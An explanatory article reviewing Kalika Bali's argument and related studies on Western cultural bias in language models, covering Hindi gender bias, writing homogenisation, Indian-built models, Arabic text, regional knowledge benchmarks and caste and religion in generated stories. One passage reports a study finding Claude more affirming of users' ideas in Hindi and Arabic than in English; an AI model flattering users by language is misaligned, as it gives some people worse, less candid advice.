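# Kalika Bali on cultural bias and the cultural alignment of large language models

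## Bali's argument that AI models carry Western assumptions

Kalika Bali is an Indian linguist and a Senior Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research India, where she works on speech and language technology for communities that the industry has mostly neglected. She said in a Microsoft Research podcast that she first studied chemistry, came across linguistics while picking up an application form for her sister, and was teaching it in Fiji when a Belgian speech company that wanted to start on Indian languages contacted her. According to her Microsoft Research staff profile, *Kalika Bali*, she has worked on language technology for more than two decades and was named to the first TIME100 AI list in 2023. When she first wanted to work on Hindi, India's biggest language, people asked why she didn't work on German instead.

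Bali argues that large language models (LLMs) carry Western assumptions into every society that uses them. These models, which include the ones behind chatbots, are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Researchers call the problem cultural bias, a model's tendency to treat one culture's knowledge, norms or values as the default. She traces it to the text that models learn from and the people who build them, and she objects to companies shipping the result abroad unchanged. She made much of this case at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, in remarks reported in Outlook Business' *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality* (2026). The summit was the first in a series of global AI meetings to be held in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to the Carnegie Endowment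 (2026).

### How a model acquires assumptions

Training has two broad stages, and assumptions can enter at both. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in passages from a huge body of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. If "my favourite festival is" comes before "Christmas" far more often than before "Onam" in the text, the model will give Christmas the higher probability, even though nobody programmed in Christmas as the normal choice. When a question doesn't mention a place, the most probable answer serves as the default.

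In the second stage, tuning, people write sample answers or pick the better of two, usually following a company's guidelines. Further training then pushes the model towards the answers they wrote or chose. Tuners who think good advice is frank and puts the individual first will reward that kind of advice, even if they don't mean to favour any culture.

### The web and the builders

Bali's argument begins with the text used to train models. In an interview for Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022), she explained that models work best in English because English dominates the internet, and called their weakness in other languages "really a data problem". English makes up roughly half of all web content, according to Hult's *AI chatbots struggle to function beyond English* (2025). *Sunipa Dev* (2025), Innovators Under 35's profile of a Google researcher, reports that fewer than 20% of people speak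 English, yet some experts estimate that it makes up over 90% of the text that goes into LLMs. If the web and training figures are both roughly right, the web's imbalance explains only part of English's overrepresentation in training text, and developers add to it when they choose what to keep.

Text that is mostly English is not necessarily mostly Western, since many Indians write in English. Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024), in *Akal Badi ya Bias*, a study of gender bias in Hindi with Bali as its last author, point out that even social media posts from India are mostly in English, because the people posting are mostly urban. There is some separate evidence of a Western skew. Hada and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that placed about half of Reddit's desktop traffic in the United States. MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, reports a Harvard study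 that compared a model's answers with those of people around the world and found them closest to the values of Western societies. This part of the argument is well supported. In Bali's comparison, a model can know a great deal about India and still look at it as an outsider would.

Bali's claim about the people who build models is less well supported. She said at the summit that most of them come from similar backgrounds and often treat their own norms as universal, but she added, "I am making an assumption here", and gave no figures on who builds models. She also did not discuss the many people in poorer countries whom companies pay to label training data, and who make the group that works on a model more varied than its designers. That may change little if the labellers follow instructions written elsewhere. Hiring a more varied workforce would therefore not solve the problem unless those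 people also had a say in what counts as a good answer. Bali told Stanford that she believes the people building LLMs do not want to do it inequitably, and that they may need to be more aware of the effects.

### Caste, race and gender

Before release, developers test models against a list of harmful outputs. Bali argues that this list, too, reflects local concerns. "Race is not my primary social concern. Caste is," she said in New Delhi, adding that most models from the West have little understanding of caste, the hereditary ranking that still shapes marriage, work and status in India. A team that checks for racial slurs and stereotypes could pass a model that still produces caste stereotypes an Indian reader would spot at once. How models actually treat caste is an empirical question, which an audit of caste and religion that she co-authored examines.

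Bali applies her argument even to gender, which looks like a harder case because every society has it. She told Microsoft Research that with gender bias "all that understanding comes from a very Western perspective", developed for languages like English, and that it carries over badly to Indian ones. *Akal Badi ya Bias* examines how well it carries over. (The title plays on a Hindi proverb asking whether wisdom or the buffalo is greater.) Researchers need biased sentences in a language before they can measure gender bias in it. Hada and colleagues tried the usual ways of collecting them, most of which other teams had devised for English or Chinese, and then read samples of the results.

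| How the team looked for biased sentences | Sentences checked | Share that passed as biased |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi news sentences closest in meaning to biased English ones | 200 | 20% |
| Biased English sentences, machine-translated into Hindi | 100 | 24% |
| Biased Chinese sentences, machine-translated into Hindi | 100 | 33% |
| YouTube comments flagged by a classifier that had learned from Chinese data | 100 | 36% |
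| YouTube comments ranked highest by a scorer that had learned from English data | 100 | 21% |
| Hindi sentences containing adjectives associated with women | 400 | 3% with one language model, none with another |

The translated sentences also had to make sense in India to pass. The software translated "teacher" as the overly formal *adhyapak*, though a Hindi speaker in conversation would just say "teacher", and it made some sentences ungrammatical.

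Not all of this counts against English-based notions of gender bias. The team ran no matching search in English, so it is unclear how much better the same methods would have done there. The team suggests that news text contains few biased sentences because editors have already removed them, and that the classifier did poorly partly because it had not been trained on social media comments. Those problems would affect an English study as well.

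At a workshop in Lucknow with 14 women aged 18 to 24, the organisers found that Hindi has no word for "bias" in the English sense. The nearest words mean discrimination, favouritism or exclusion. The group struggled to agree on a definition but produced more than 80 sentences of the kind the team wanted.

In Kannauj, another district of Uttar Pradesh, 15 women from low-income backgrounds read sets of four sentences and marked the most and least biased in each. GPT-3.5 had written the sentences in English, and people had translated them. The women's agreement with one another was about 0.08, which the team interpreted as random answering, and in 30% of cases a woman chose the same sentence as both most and least biased. This was partly because many of the women could not follow the video training, and partly because of the sentences themselves. Native speakers reviewed the whole set and found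 that about 30% did not fit life in rural India: 11% had no clear meaning in Hindi, 17% used words such as "dating" or "cowboy", and 2% described things like Thanksgiving or mowing the lawn.

Earlier in the same study, six co-authors read 1,800 English sentences that GPT had generated by a similar method, and rejected only about 8% as nonsensical for India. The two batches differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, the six were university-educated Indians and native Hindi speakers, and much that seems to have looked normal to them made no sense in a village in Kannauj. The gap Bali describes between Western builders and Indian users also exists within India.

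### Exporting a model unchanged

The last step in Bali's argument concerns the export of AI systems. She said at the summit that if someone builds a system in one context and exports it everywhere else without adapting it, "that is, in effect, colonialism".

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) ran an experiment on this, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. Bali was not involved, though Vashistha was one of her co-authors on *Akal Badi ya Bias* and a Microsoft programme supplied some of the funding. The team recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online, all of whom had always lived in their own country. Participants were randomly assigned to write unaided (24 Indians, 29 Americans) or with inline suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model (36 Indians, 29 Americans). Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: one each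 about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The instructions to GPT-4o did not mention any country. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival, but the suggestions adjusted when a writer typed enough Indian context.

The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then scored how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. The effect size was 0.44 (Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages relative to the spread of scores, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium). Essays also grew more alike within each country, by 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans, so part of the change came from everyone drifting towards the AI's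 style.

The suggestions changed the Indians' writing more than the Americans', however. When only the Indians had suggestions, their essays moved closer to unaided American writing by 0.22. When only the Americans had them, their essays moved closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. The Indians' range of vocabulary was measurably different from the Americans' at the start but became indistinguishable from it, while the Americans' range did not change. A simple program that guessed each writer's country from the text was right 90.6% of the time on unaided essays and 83.5% on assisted ones. On the leave emails alone, which hardly mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60% when writers had suggestions. The content also became less specific. An unaided essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while an assisted one talked about lights, sweets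 and "happiness and warmth".

I trust the effect sizes here more than the significance tests, because the tests treat thousands of essay pairs as independent when they come from a few dozen people.

The homogenising effect is modest, and some of its lopsidedness may be because the Indians used the suggestions more. Suggested text made up 53% of their essays on average, compared with 42% for the Americans.

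The paper's other main finding, that Americans gained more efficiency, holds only for the speed gained from each accepted suggestion. Suggestions cut the Indians' average time per task by 35%, from 278 seconds to 180, and the Americans' by 30%, from 232 to 161, with no significant difference between the two reductions. The experiment also did not establish that people's own preferences changed. Sushi appeared in three of the assisted Indian essays and in none of the unaided ones, and the share of Indians choosing an Indian public figure went from 13 of 24 to 16 of 36, but these numbers are too small to rely on.

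GPT-4o is also an old model. PulseAugur's *AI models show Western bias, homogenizing values across cultures* describes an audit in which GPT-5.4 and two rivals gave individualistic advice even to users in collectivist societies, with some of the largest mismatches in India. It is a weak source because it is a machine-written summary.

Agarwal and colleagues think at least some of this amounts to colonialism, which they define as Western nations indirectly controlling former colonies by economic, political, cultural or technological means. Bali's definition is broader. Taken literally, it would cover almost any product that a company sells abroad without changing it, so much depends on what she meant by another word she used, "impose".

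Google's Chrome and Edge, which is made by Bali's employer, Microsoft, both have autocomplete on by default, and users cannot give it instructions as they can a chatbot. Bali described a deeper kind of dependence to Stanford in 2022. A small community in Finland or the Russian Arctic, she said, could once build its own translation system from open-source tools with a little help, but with large models it has to wait for a company or a rich university to take an interest, which might not happen in a hundred years.

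But India's position differs from that of a small Arctic community. Tech Policy Press' *AI's English problem and why we should care* notes that the Indian firm Sarvam has built its own foundation models, and ThePrint reports that OpenAI has introduced a framework for evaluating AI systems on Indian culture and language. Testing a model on India falls far short of adapting it, but it does suggest that "without adaptation" need not remain true of companies' models. The colonialism charge is a judgement about power and dependence, and the writing experiment gives it some support but cannot prove it.

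### "Everybody's problem"

Bali rejects the idea of giving the Global South special attention. She said in New Delhi that talk of a "Global South problem" implies that societies there have exceptional characteristics that Northern societies lack, and that this assumption can itself distort how people design technology. In her view, nothing needs to be done only for the Global South, because whatever developers build has to work for the whole world.

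At the same summit, Amitabh Kant, a former head of the Indian government's policy think tank, urged the countries of the Global South to build their own multilingual models, according to Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026). The article also reported the worry that these countries supply much of the training data and may then find the products too expensive. Kant's position is compatible with Bali's, but he wants India to build models, while she holds the makers of the big models responsible for everyone they sell to. Her own research sometimes uses the framing she dislikes. *Akal Badi ya Bias* contrasts the Global North with the Global South from its abstract onwards.

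Her alternative also contains a tension, because she faults developers for treating their norms as universal but asks for universal protocols and for benchmarks that work across cultures. The most likely way to reconcile the two is to use the same procedure everywhere and let the content vary. A developer could ask people in each place which social divisions do the most damage there, and test for those. The answer would probably include caste in Uttar Pradesh and race in Alabama.

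## Why knowing a language is not knowing a culture

At a conference in Singapore in July 2025, Bali compared most LLMs to a scholar studying Asia on a Fulbright, an American academic exchange grant. The scholar knows a lot about a country but has "an outsider's gaze" on its culture, she said in remarks that Hult reported. Her example was an arithmetic problem in which John and Mary must divide a key lime pie into five parts. A generic model will translate it directly, but most people in India don't know what a pie is, let alone a key lime pie. The pie is supposed to help pupils picture the problem, but those who don't know what it is have to puzzle over that as well. Some would still get the right answer by ignoring the pie and dividing by five.

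The model in this example is fluent, meaning it produces correct and natural sentences, but it lacks local knowledge. Local knowledge covers a society's things and customs, such as the fact that passing food with the left hand offends many Indians. It doesn't require the local language, since Bali and her co-authors collected DOSA, a dataset of Indian objects, dishes and practices, in English. Agreement on values is separate from both fluency and local knowledge. It means that a model answers as people there would when the question is about, say, religion or how to govern a country. Researchers call how closely a model's answers match a given group's knowledge, norms and values cultural alignment.

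### Models built for Indian users

Several companies and research groups have built LLMs for India, mostly by training a global model further on text in Hindi and other Indian languages. If learning a language also taught a model the culture, these models should be culturally closer to Indians than the global ones are. *Fluent but Culturally Distant* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six of them with six global models. Bali is not an author, but her Microsoft colleague and frequent co-author Sunayana Sitaram is, as are two researchers who ran the writing experiment described earlier.

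To test values, the team scored each model's answers against those of real populations:

1. They took questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, which polls national samples. One asks whether drinking alcohol is acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. They kept 94 questions on which Indians and Americans clearly differed.
2. For each question they read off the probability that the model gave to every answer option, and scaled these to add up to 100%. Models can favour an option because of its position in the list, so the team repeated this with the options in up to 24 orders and took the average.
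3. They measured how far the model's percentages lay from each country's, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. This compares both sets of percentages with the average of the two, and runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap. Similarity is 1 minus the distance.
4. They subtracted the model's similarity to Americans from its similarity to Indians. A negative result means an American lean.
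5. They divided the result by the distance between the two countries on that question, which is the largest lean possible. The final score runs from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian).

One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. The table shows the answers from both populations, Sarvam-M (made by the Indian firm Sarvam) and Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Answer | Indians | Americans | Sarvam-M | Llama 3.1 |
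|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | 4% | <1% | <1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | <1% | <1% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% | <1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% | 99% |
| Refused | 19% | <1% | <1% | <1% |

These percentages make Sarvam-M about 0.23 similar to Indians and 0.59 similar to Americans, a difference of −0.36. The distance between the two countries is about 0.52, so the final score is roughly −0.7. Part of the mismatch is overconfidence, because the model's answers are far more uniform than either population's. Even a model that always gave the most common Indian answer, "very good", would be only about 0.30 similar to Indians. The score measures a model's distance from a population, but it doesn't show whether a developer should reduce that distance. Few people would want a chatbot to endorse military rule because 53% of Indians in a survey did.

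Sarvam-M averaged −0.22 over all 94 questions, a stronger American lean than Mistral 3.1, the global model Sarvam started from. No model leaned significantly towards India. The team also tried socio-demographic prompting, which means telling a model about a person's country, religion or other traits to make it answer from that perspective. Telling the models they were an average Indian moved the score by only 0.02 on average, and asking in Hindi moved it by 0.06.

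Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that an average American is a better guide to Indian values than the models built for India. They base this on a different test, which uses ten World Values Survey questions to place countries and models on a map of values. Even on that test, Sarvam-M did better than the American average under some prompts. On the 94 opinion questions, the conclusion does not hold for most of these models. Americans' average similarity to Indians was 0.48, while four of the six models scored between 0.54 and 0.61. But those four were about as similar to Americans as to Indians, or more so, and a model that spreads its answers evenly will look moderately similar to almost anyone.

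The tests of local knowledge allow a cleaner comparison, because a model and the model it was built from can answer the same questions. The etiquette questions came in several versions, including some that named only the country and others that stated the rule.

| Share of correct answers | Mistral 3.1 | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about Indian culture (46 questions) | 81% | 79% |
| Facts about American culture (20 questions) | 92% | 87% |
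| Indian etiquette, only the country named (29 questions) | 61% | 35% |
| American etiquette, only the country named | 56% | 60% |
| Indian etiquette, rule spelled out | 78% | 64% |

The drop from 81% to 79% is about one question out of 46, so it means very little, even though it was statistically significant in the team's test. The fall on Indian etiquette is much larger and leaves Sarvam-M close to the 33% expected from random guessing. For example, Mistral correctly answered that it was unacceptable for a guest at a dinner in India to pass the salt with her left hand, but Sarvam-M got this wrong. Some of the loss may be unrelated to India, because Sarvam-M also did 14 points worse when the question included the rule. Still, the extra training in Indian languages did not add the local knowledge one might expect.

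The same happened when 115 Indians wrote short essays, some of them with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly closer to unaided Indian writing, with a similarity score of 0.575 against 0.559 for GPT-4o. Unlike GPT-4o, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali as a favourite festival. But 92% of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian, and it suggested a barbecue to a participant writing about India's Independence Day.

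The team suspects the training data is the cause. The developers of at least three of the Indian models machine-translated English instructions and answers into Hindi or other Indian languages and added only a little text by native writers. Translation can't be the full explanation, since Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have trained from scratch, also leaned strongly American. The models tested are fairly small, so the results may not hold for the larger ones that Indian firms are now building.

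### Arabic text with Western contents

Even models trained only on Arabic text show a Western bias, which suggests that English training data is not the only cause. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models in Arabic, including several trained only on Arabic. They collected Twitter posts clearly about Arab life, blanked out a name, dish, drink or place, and compared the probabilities each model gave to Arab and Western candidates for the gap. A model that took the context into account would give the Western candidate the higher probability in almost none of the pairs. The models did so in roughly 40 to 60% of them, and the Arabic-only models also scored high, though mostly lower than the multilingual ones.

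A score near 50% is better described as indifference than as a preference for Western things, as the team describes it, because choosing at random would produce the same score. But the indifference is striking when a sentence has just mentioned Islamic prayer and the model suggests an alcoholic drink.

Naous and colleagues then compared six Arabic datasets that developers use for training. Arabic Wikipedia, which many consider one of the best sources, was the most Western because many of its articles are about Western subjects. General web text also ranked high, possibly because much of it is machine-translated. Local news and tweets were the least Western. So a developer who wants a model to be accurate about Arab life has to look at what the Arabic text is about and who wrote it.

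*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025), a follow-up, found that models recognise Western names and places better than Arab ones in Arabic, but that the gap is much smaller in English. A model can apparently handle Arab names and places better in English than in Arabic.

### When the language changes the values

The best evidence that language and values are linked comes from *Claude's values across models and languages*, a study that the American company Anthropic published about its own chatbot in July 2026. It sampled 309,815 conversations on subjective tasks equally from three versions of Claude and 20 languages. Another run of Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each reply. The researchers then condensed the values into four scales based on which ones tended to occur together, and controlled for the task, the topic and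 the values users expressed.

Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and affirmed people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good the plan is.

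The Decoder points out that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the controls, and that a Claude model assigned the labels, which may therefore still contain some language bias. But with a sample this large, it is hard to argue that language has no effect on values.

The study does not show that Claude moves towards the values of the people who speak each language, because it never compared Claude's values with theirs. Claude's warmth in Hindi might reflect how Hindi speakers prefer to give feedback. It might also mean that training for consistent behaviour works less well in languages with less data, in which case the person with the business plan is getting worse advice. Anthropic considers both explanations possible and doesn't yet know the cause. On contested moral questions, the magazine The Argument found that models tend to express liberal, secular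 values even in languages whose typical speakers do not share them. Claude could therefore be friendlier in Hindi and still be the outsider Bali describes.

### Messages from Nairobi

Code-mixing, using two or more languages within one sentence, is normal for much of the world. Bali's work on it includes *Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a co-authored study of messages from two WhatsApp groups in which young people living with HIV in Nairobi's informal settlements talked to one another and to a medical facilitator. They wrote in English, Swahili and Sheng, the city's youth slang, often all at once. The researchers wanted to help the facilitator by flagging negative messages, so they asked seven models to label 3,719 messages as positive, negative or neutral and to explain each label.

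The small model Mistral-7b scored highest on the usual measure of accuracy, just ahead of GPT-4. This ranking means little, because 94% of the messages were neutral and a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored very well. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo were better at finding the 137 negative messages, which mattered most to the facilitator. Only 24 of those messages were purely in English.

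The lead author, who knows the languages, then read the models' explanations for 261 messages. One message, *Kama hauko shule shindaapo*, means "if you are not in school, stay there". GPT-4 translated it correctly but labelled it neutral advice, missing that it was a put-down telling someone who is out of school to keep out of the discussion. Llama-2 correctly labelled it negative, but only because it had misread the sentence as saying that school was closed. On this message, an accuracy score alone would have ranked Llama-2 above GPT-4, even though GPT-4 translated the Swahili better.

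All seven models are now several generations old, so the study is useful mainly for its method. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up without Bali, returned to the same chats with some newer models and two Kenyan annotators in their early twenties. The best models scored about 0.9 out of 1 on messages where the annotators agreed. Even insiders can disagree about what a message means, though these two did so on only 76 of 6,197 messages. For example, one took "U can't see the future but God can" as neutral and the other as reassuring.

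### Translation as a source of training data

Bali faces the same difficulty in her own work. According to Hult, she is exploring synthetic data, which here means machine-translating the abundant English content online into languages that have little of their own. This may be the only way to get enough text for a dialect with almost no digital presence, and a model can learn a good deal of grammar and vocabulary from the translations.

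But translated text that teaches a model grammar also carries over foreign details such as the key lime pie. In *Bridging the Culture Gap*, Azime, Belay and colleagues (2026) note that most multilingual sets of maths problems are translations, which typically keep the people, organisations and currencies of the English originals. They propose having LLMs replace these with local ones. That could turn the pie into a roti, but it would do much less for a translated conversation in which a 25-year-old asks whether to take a job in another city and nobody mentions the parents. The Indian models that leaned American had learned partly from translated conversations and instructions, so adding more could make a model more fluent in an Indian language without making its answers reflect the culture any better.

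## Measuring what models know of Indian cultures and whom they depict

Two studies that Bali co-authored examine the outsider's gaze. One tests whether models recognise things that people in different parts of India consider their own. The other counts the castes and religions that appear when a model writes stories set in India. A model could do well in the first study and badly in the second, because it may be able to describe a Muslim wedding but never write about one unless a user asks.

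### A guessing game about everyday culture

People find it hard to list what makes up their own culture, since much of it seems too ordinary to mention. Asked what is typical of their state, they tend to name what it is already famous for. The web leaves out similar things, and what it includes is often written from an outsider's point of view. Wikipedia, for instance, explained the dosa by comparing it to a crepe, which people in South India would not do.

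In *DOSA*, Seth, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) used a survey followed by a game to try to collect social artifacts beyond the obvious ones. Social artifacts are objects, dishes, festivals, places or practices that members of a culture recognise as part of it. The survey asked people to choose the Indian state that best represented their cultural identity and name five artifacts that many others from there would know. It yielded 267 artifacts. The abstract mentions 19 subcultures, but the team could not collect data in Madhya Pradesh, so the dataset covers 18 states.

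Six new people from each state then played a version of the party game Taboo in pairs. One player described an artifact in up to five simple sentences, without using synonyms for it. The other had two guesses and could not ask questions. For the *jappi*, a bamboo hat from Assam, one clue was that farmers, fishermen and tea-garden workers wear it.

After the game, the researchers asked each pair what else belonged on the list. The players had noticed that many of the survey's artifacts were popular all over India, and one said the game had reminded them of things that are "very implicit to us". The pairs added 348 artifacts, more than the survey had produced. The full dataset has 615 artifacts from 260 participants.

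Four models then took the guesser's place: GPT-4, Google's Palm 2, Llama 2 and Falcon. They received the players' clues and the state's name, and had a second try if the first answer was wrong. In Kerala, GPT-4 identified 10 of the 16 survey artifacts on the first try and 2 more on the second, for a score of 0.75. In Chhattisgarh, one of India's poorer states, it identified 2 of 9, for a score of 0.22. One more correct guess would have raised that score by 0.11.

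The table shows GPT-4's results in six states and overall, with the counts worked out from the paper's rounded scores.

| State | Artifacts from the survey | Artifacts added after the game |
|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 12 of 16 | 9 of 13 |
| Maharashtra | 11 of 16 | 11 of 18 |
| Punjab | 13 of 20 | 12 of 25 |
| Haryana | 7 of 12 | 0 of 17 |
| Assam | 5 of 11 | 5 of 56 |
| Chhattisgarh | 2 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
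| All states | about 57% | about 28% |

The survey artifacts are weak evidence for Seth and colleagues' conclusion that models know some states much better than others. The lists are so short that state scores would be about as uneven even if GPT-4 had the same 57% chance of getting every artifact right (chi-squared test, p ≈ 0.4).

The artifacts added after the game are much better evidence, because the differences there are far too large to be chance. Some of these differences may reflect how many artifacts the players listed. The Assamese players added 56, and the fiftieth thing people think of is probably more obscure than the tenth. But that doesn't explain Haryana, where GPT-4 got none of 17. It is also unclear how hard the clues were, because the paper gives no success rate for the human guessers.

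Models generally leaned towards the more popular of two similar artifacts. For example, they confused the festivals of Teej and Karwa Chauth, even when the prompt named the state and included clues specific to the festival. Women fast for their husbands' long lives at both, but Teej belongs mainly to Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan, while Karwa Chauth is Punjabi and well known from Bollywood films.

The study has other limits. It was entirely in English, which excluded many people and probably some artifacts that have no English name. States are a rough stand-in for cultures, and the team found that people from the same large state, such as Karnataka, differed on what things were called and how to use them. The researchers argue that their players were diverse in caste and class because Indian public universities have admission quotas, but they did not ask players about these.

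### Regional knowledge in newer models

All four models are now very old. Later tests give much higher scores, partly because their questions are easier. *SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) has 21,853 multiple-choice questions covering all of India's states and territories, and GPT-4o got 87% right. But the questions draw on Wikipedia, a travel site, the *Times of India* and similar sources, the kind of text models learn from, and a model has a 25% chance of guessing the right option. So the rise from 57% to 87% can't be read as progress. The regional pattern persisted. Models did worst on north-eastern states such as Sikkim and Tripura, poorly on Bihar and Jharkhand, and fairly well on Delhi and Maharashtra.

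Much of the same team built *DRISHTIKON* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which pairs each question with a picture and repeats it in 15 languages, 64,288 items in all. GPT-4o-mini was among the best models. Accuracy was lowest in Sindhi, Konkani and Kannada, in some cases more than 40% below English. Since the questions were the same in every language, a lack of cultural knowledge can't explain that gap. A model that can answer a question in English may be unable to answer it in Kannada. Some of the gap may also come from translation errors, because Google's Gemini translated the questions and people checked only samples.

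In the most recent and most demanding of these tests, *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five regions 611 questions about everyday life. They accepted an answer for a region if at least four of the five people agreed. The most common gift for new parents, for example, was bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, but they agreed on only 52 of them.

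Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, then answered the questions for each region. Only 13 to 21% of their answers were fully correct, but another 61 to 75% were partly correct and only 11 to 18% were wrong. Under the strict marking, an answer lost half its credit if it left out a detail or added one that the local people hadn't mentioned. The views of five people recruited online are also weak evidence of what is customary among hundreds of millions.

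The team then removed the region from 79 questions and had the models choose between the regional answers. They chose answers from Central and North India 30 to 40% more often than expected, and those from the East and West less often than expected. Models from late 2025 therefore still defaulted to Central and North India, even though they had learned a good deal about the rest of the country.

### Who appears in the stories

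Bali has said that caste concerns her more than race does, and her second study measures how a model treats caste. India has more than 3,000 castes and subcastes, traditionally tied to occupations, and the government sorts people into a few groups for its affirmative action programmes. The Scheduled Castes are mostly Dalits, whom higher castes long treated as untouchable. The Scheduled Tribes are communities outside the caste system, and the Other Backward Classes (OBCs) are middle castes that remain disadvantaged. Everyone else counts as General, including Brahmins and other castes that have traditionally held the most power.

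In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues looked for representational bias, the showing of some groups too rarely, too often or in distorted form. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for stories about birth, wedding and death rituals in four Indian states. Half the prompts only requested a story, and the researchers worked out the religion from details such as mosques or Vedic chants. The other half also asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant, and the researchers looked up the caste in government lists.

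Each prompt had three wordings. The first was a plain request without the earlier stories. The other two showed the model its previous stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. With 100 stories for each combination, this came to 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 100 = 7,200 stories, and the team coded all of them by hand. Seth and colleagues decided against asking for a different caste or religion because the model would have done as asked. The audit therefore measures what the model writes by default and provides little evidence of what it can write.

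The table shows the share of stories about General castes, first after the plain request and then after the request for "a different" story. The population shares come from the paper, which takes them from the 2011 census.

| State | General castes in the population | Births | Weddings | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 27% | 70% → 27% | 78% → 24% | 78% → 12% |
| Odisha | 15% | 50% → 27% | 51% → 18% | 39% → 3% |
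| Tamil Nadu | 5% | 52% → 27% | 54% → 30% | 28% → 16% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 20% | 76% → 65% | 84% → 42% | 77% → 23% |

With the plain request, General castes were overrepresented in all 12 cases, usually by a very wide margin. (The paper's population shares for Uttar Pradesh add up to only 91%, but the missing 9% could not account for a gap of more than 50 points.) In Tamil Nadu, Scheduled Castes make up 24% of the population but appeared in only 2% of the birth and wedding stories.

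The reworded prompts had an inconsistent effect, as Seth and colleagues say, but a larger one than their word "limited" suggests. Asking for "a different" story lowered the General share in every case. In half the cases it ended up below the population share or within three points of it, while in the other half it stayed at least 11 points above it. Scheduled Castes still appeared in only 2% of Tamil Nadu's wedding stories.

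In Odisha, asking the model for variety raised Scheduled Tribes' share of the death stories from 16% to 70%, though they are only 22% of the state's population. Many of these stories stereotyped the characters, calling them just "tribal" without naming a tribe and portraying death as a celebration with music and dance. About 18% of the caste names in the Odisha stories seem to have been made up, compared with 2 to 5% in the other states.

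The religious mix of the stories was far more skewed. Muslims are 19% of the population of Uttar Pradesh, but after the plain request they appeared in 1% of the birth stories, 1% of the death stories and none of the wedding stories. When the request was for "a different" story, they appeared in none of the three sets. Across the four states, that wording produced Muslims in only one of the 12 sets of stories, and in 1% of the stories in that set. The paper says that Hindus were overrepresented everywhere after the plain request, but its chart shows that 83% of Odisha's death stories were Hindu, compared with 94% of the state's population. The word "ritual" may have steered the model towards Hindu ceremonies, and the team did not test a more neutral word.

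Contrary to the team's expectations, more than half of the Rajasthan wedding stories depicted a marriage between members of different caste groups (General castes, OBCs and Scheduled Castes) when the prompt asked for "another" or "a different" story. Only about 2% of actual marriages in Rajasthan are mixed in this way. The team suspects that the model picks the bride's caste and the groom's separately. Leaving out the tribes, Rajasthan's population is about 31% General, 48% OBC and 21% Scheduled Caste. If couples formed at random, the share of mixed marriages would be 1 − (0.31² + 0.48² + 0.21²), or about 63%, which is close to the share in the stories. A model that rarely mentions Dalits can thus also make caste barriers in India look much weaker than they are.

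### Does the majority take everything?

The audit's boldest claim is that bias in LLMs is "winner-take-all", meaning that a small advantage in the training data becomes near-total dominance in what the model writes. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose 60% of the relevant text is about one group and 40% about another. A model that copied these proportions would write 60 stories out of 100 about the first group. A model that raised each proportion to the fifth power (0.6⁵ is about 0.078 and 0.4⁵ about 0.010) and rescaled the results to add up to 100% would write about 88. If this is how models behave, adding more text about minorities will help less than one might hope.

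Seth and colleagues argue that this must be happening, inferring it from how rarely Indian Muslims appear in the stories despite plenty of text about them on Wikipedia and elsewhere. The team could not measure how often each group appears in GPT-4 Turbo's training data because OpenAI has not published it.

The inference is weak for caste. English text about Indian weddings may well be mostly about General castes, in which case the model could be reproducing its training data accurately. The results don't look winner-take-all either, since OBCs still accounted for 61% of the Tamil Nadu stories about death in response to the plain request.

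The case is stronger for religion, because it is hard to believe that the training data contains almost no descriptions of Muslim weddings in Uttar Pradesh. But Hindus are a large majority there, so the result doesn't show that a small advantage is enough to skew the stories this much. Cubing the state's actual Hindu and Muslim shares, 80% and 19%, and rescaling them to total 100% gives about 99% and 1%, almost exactly the shares in the birth stories.

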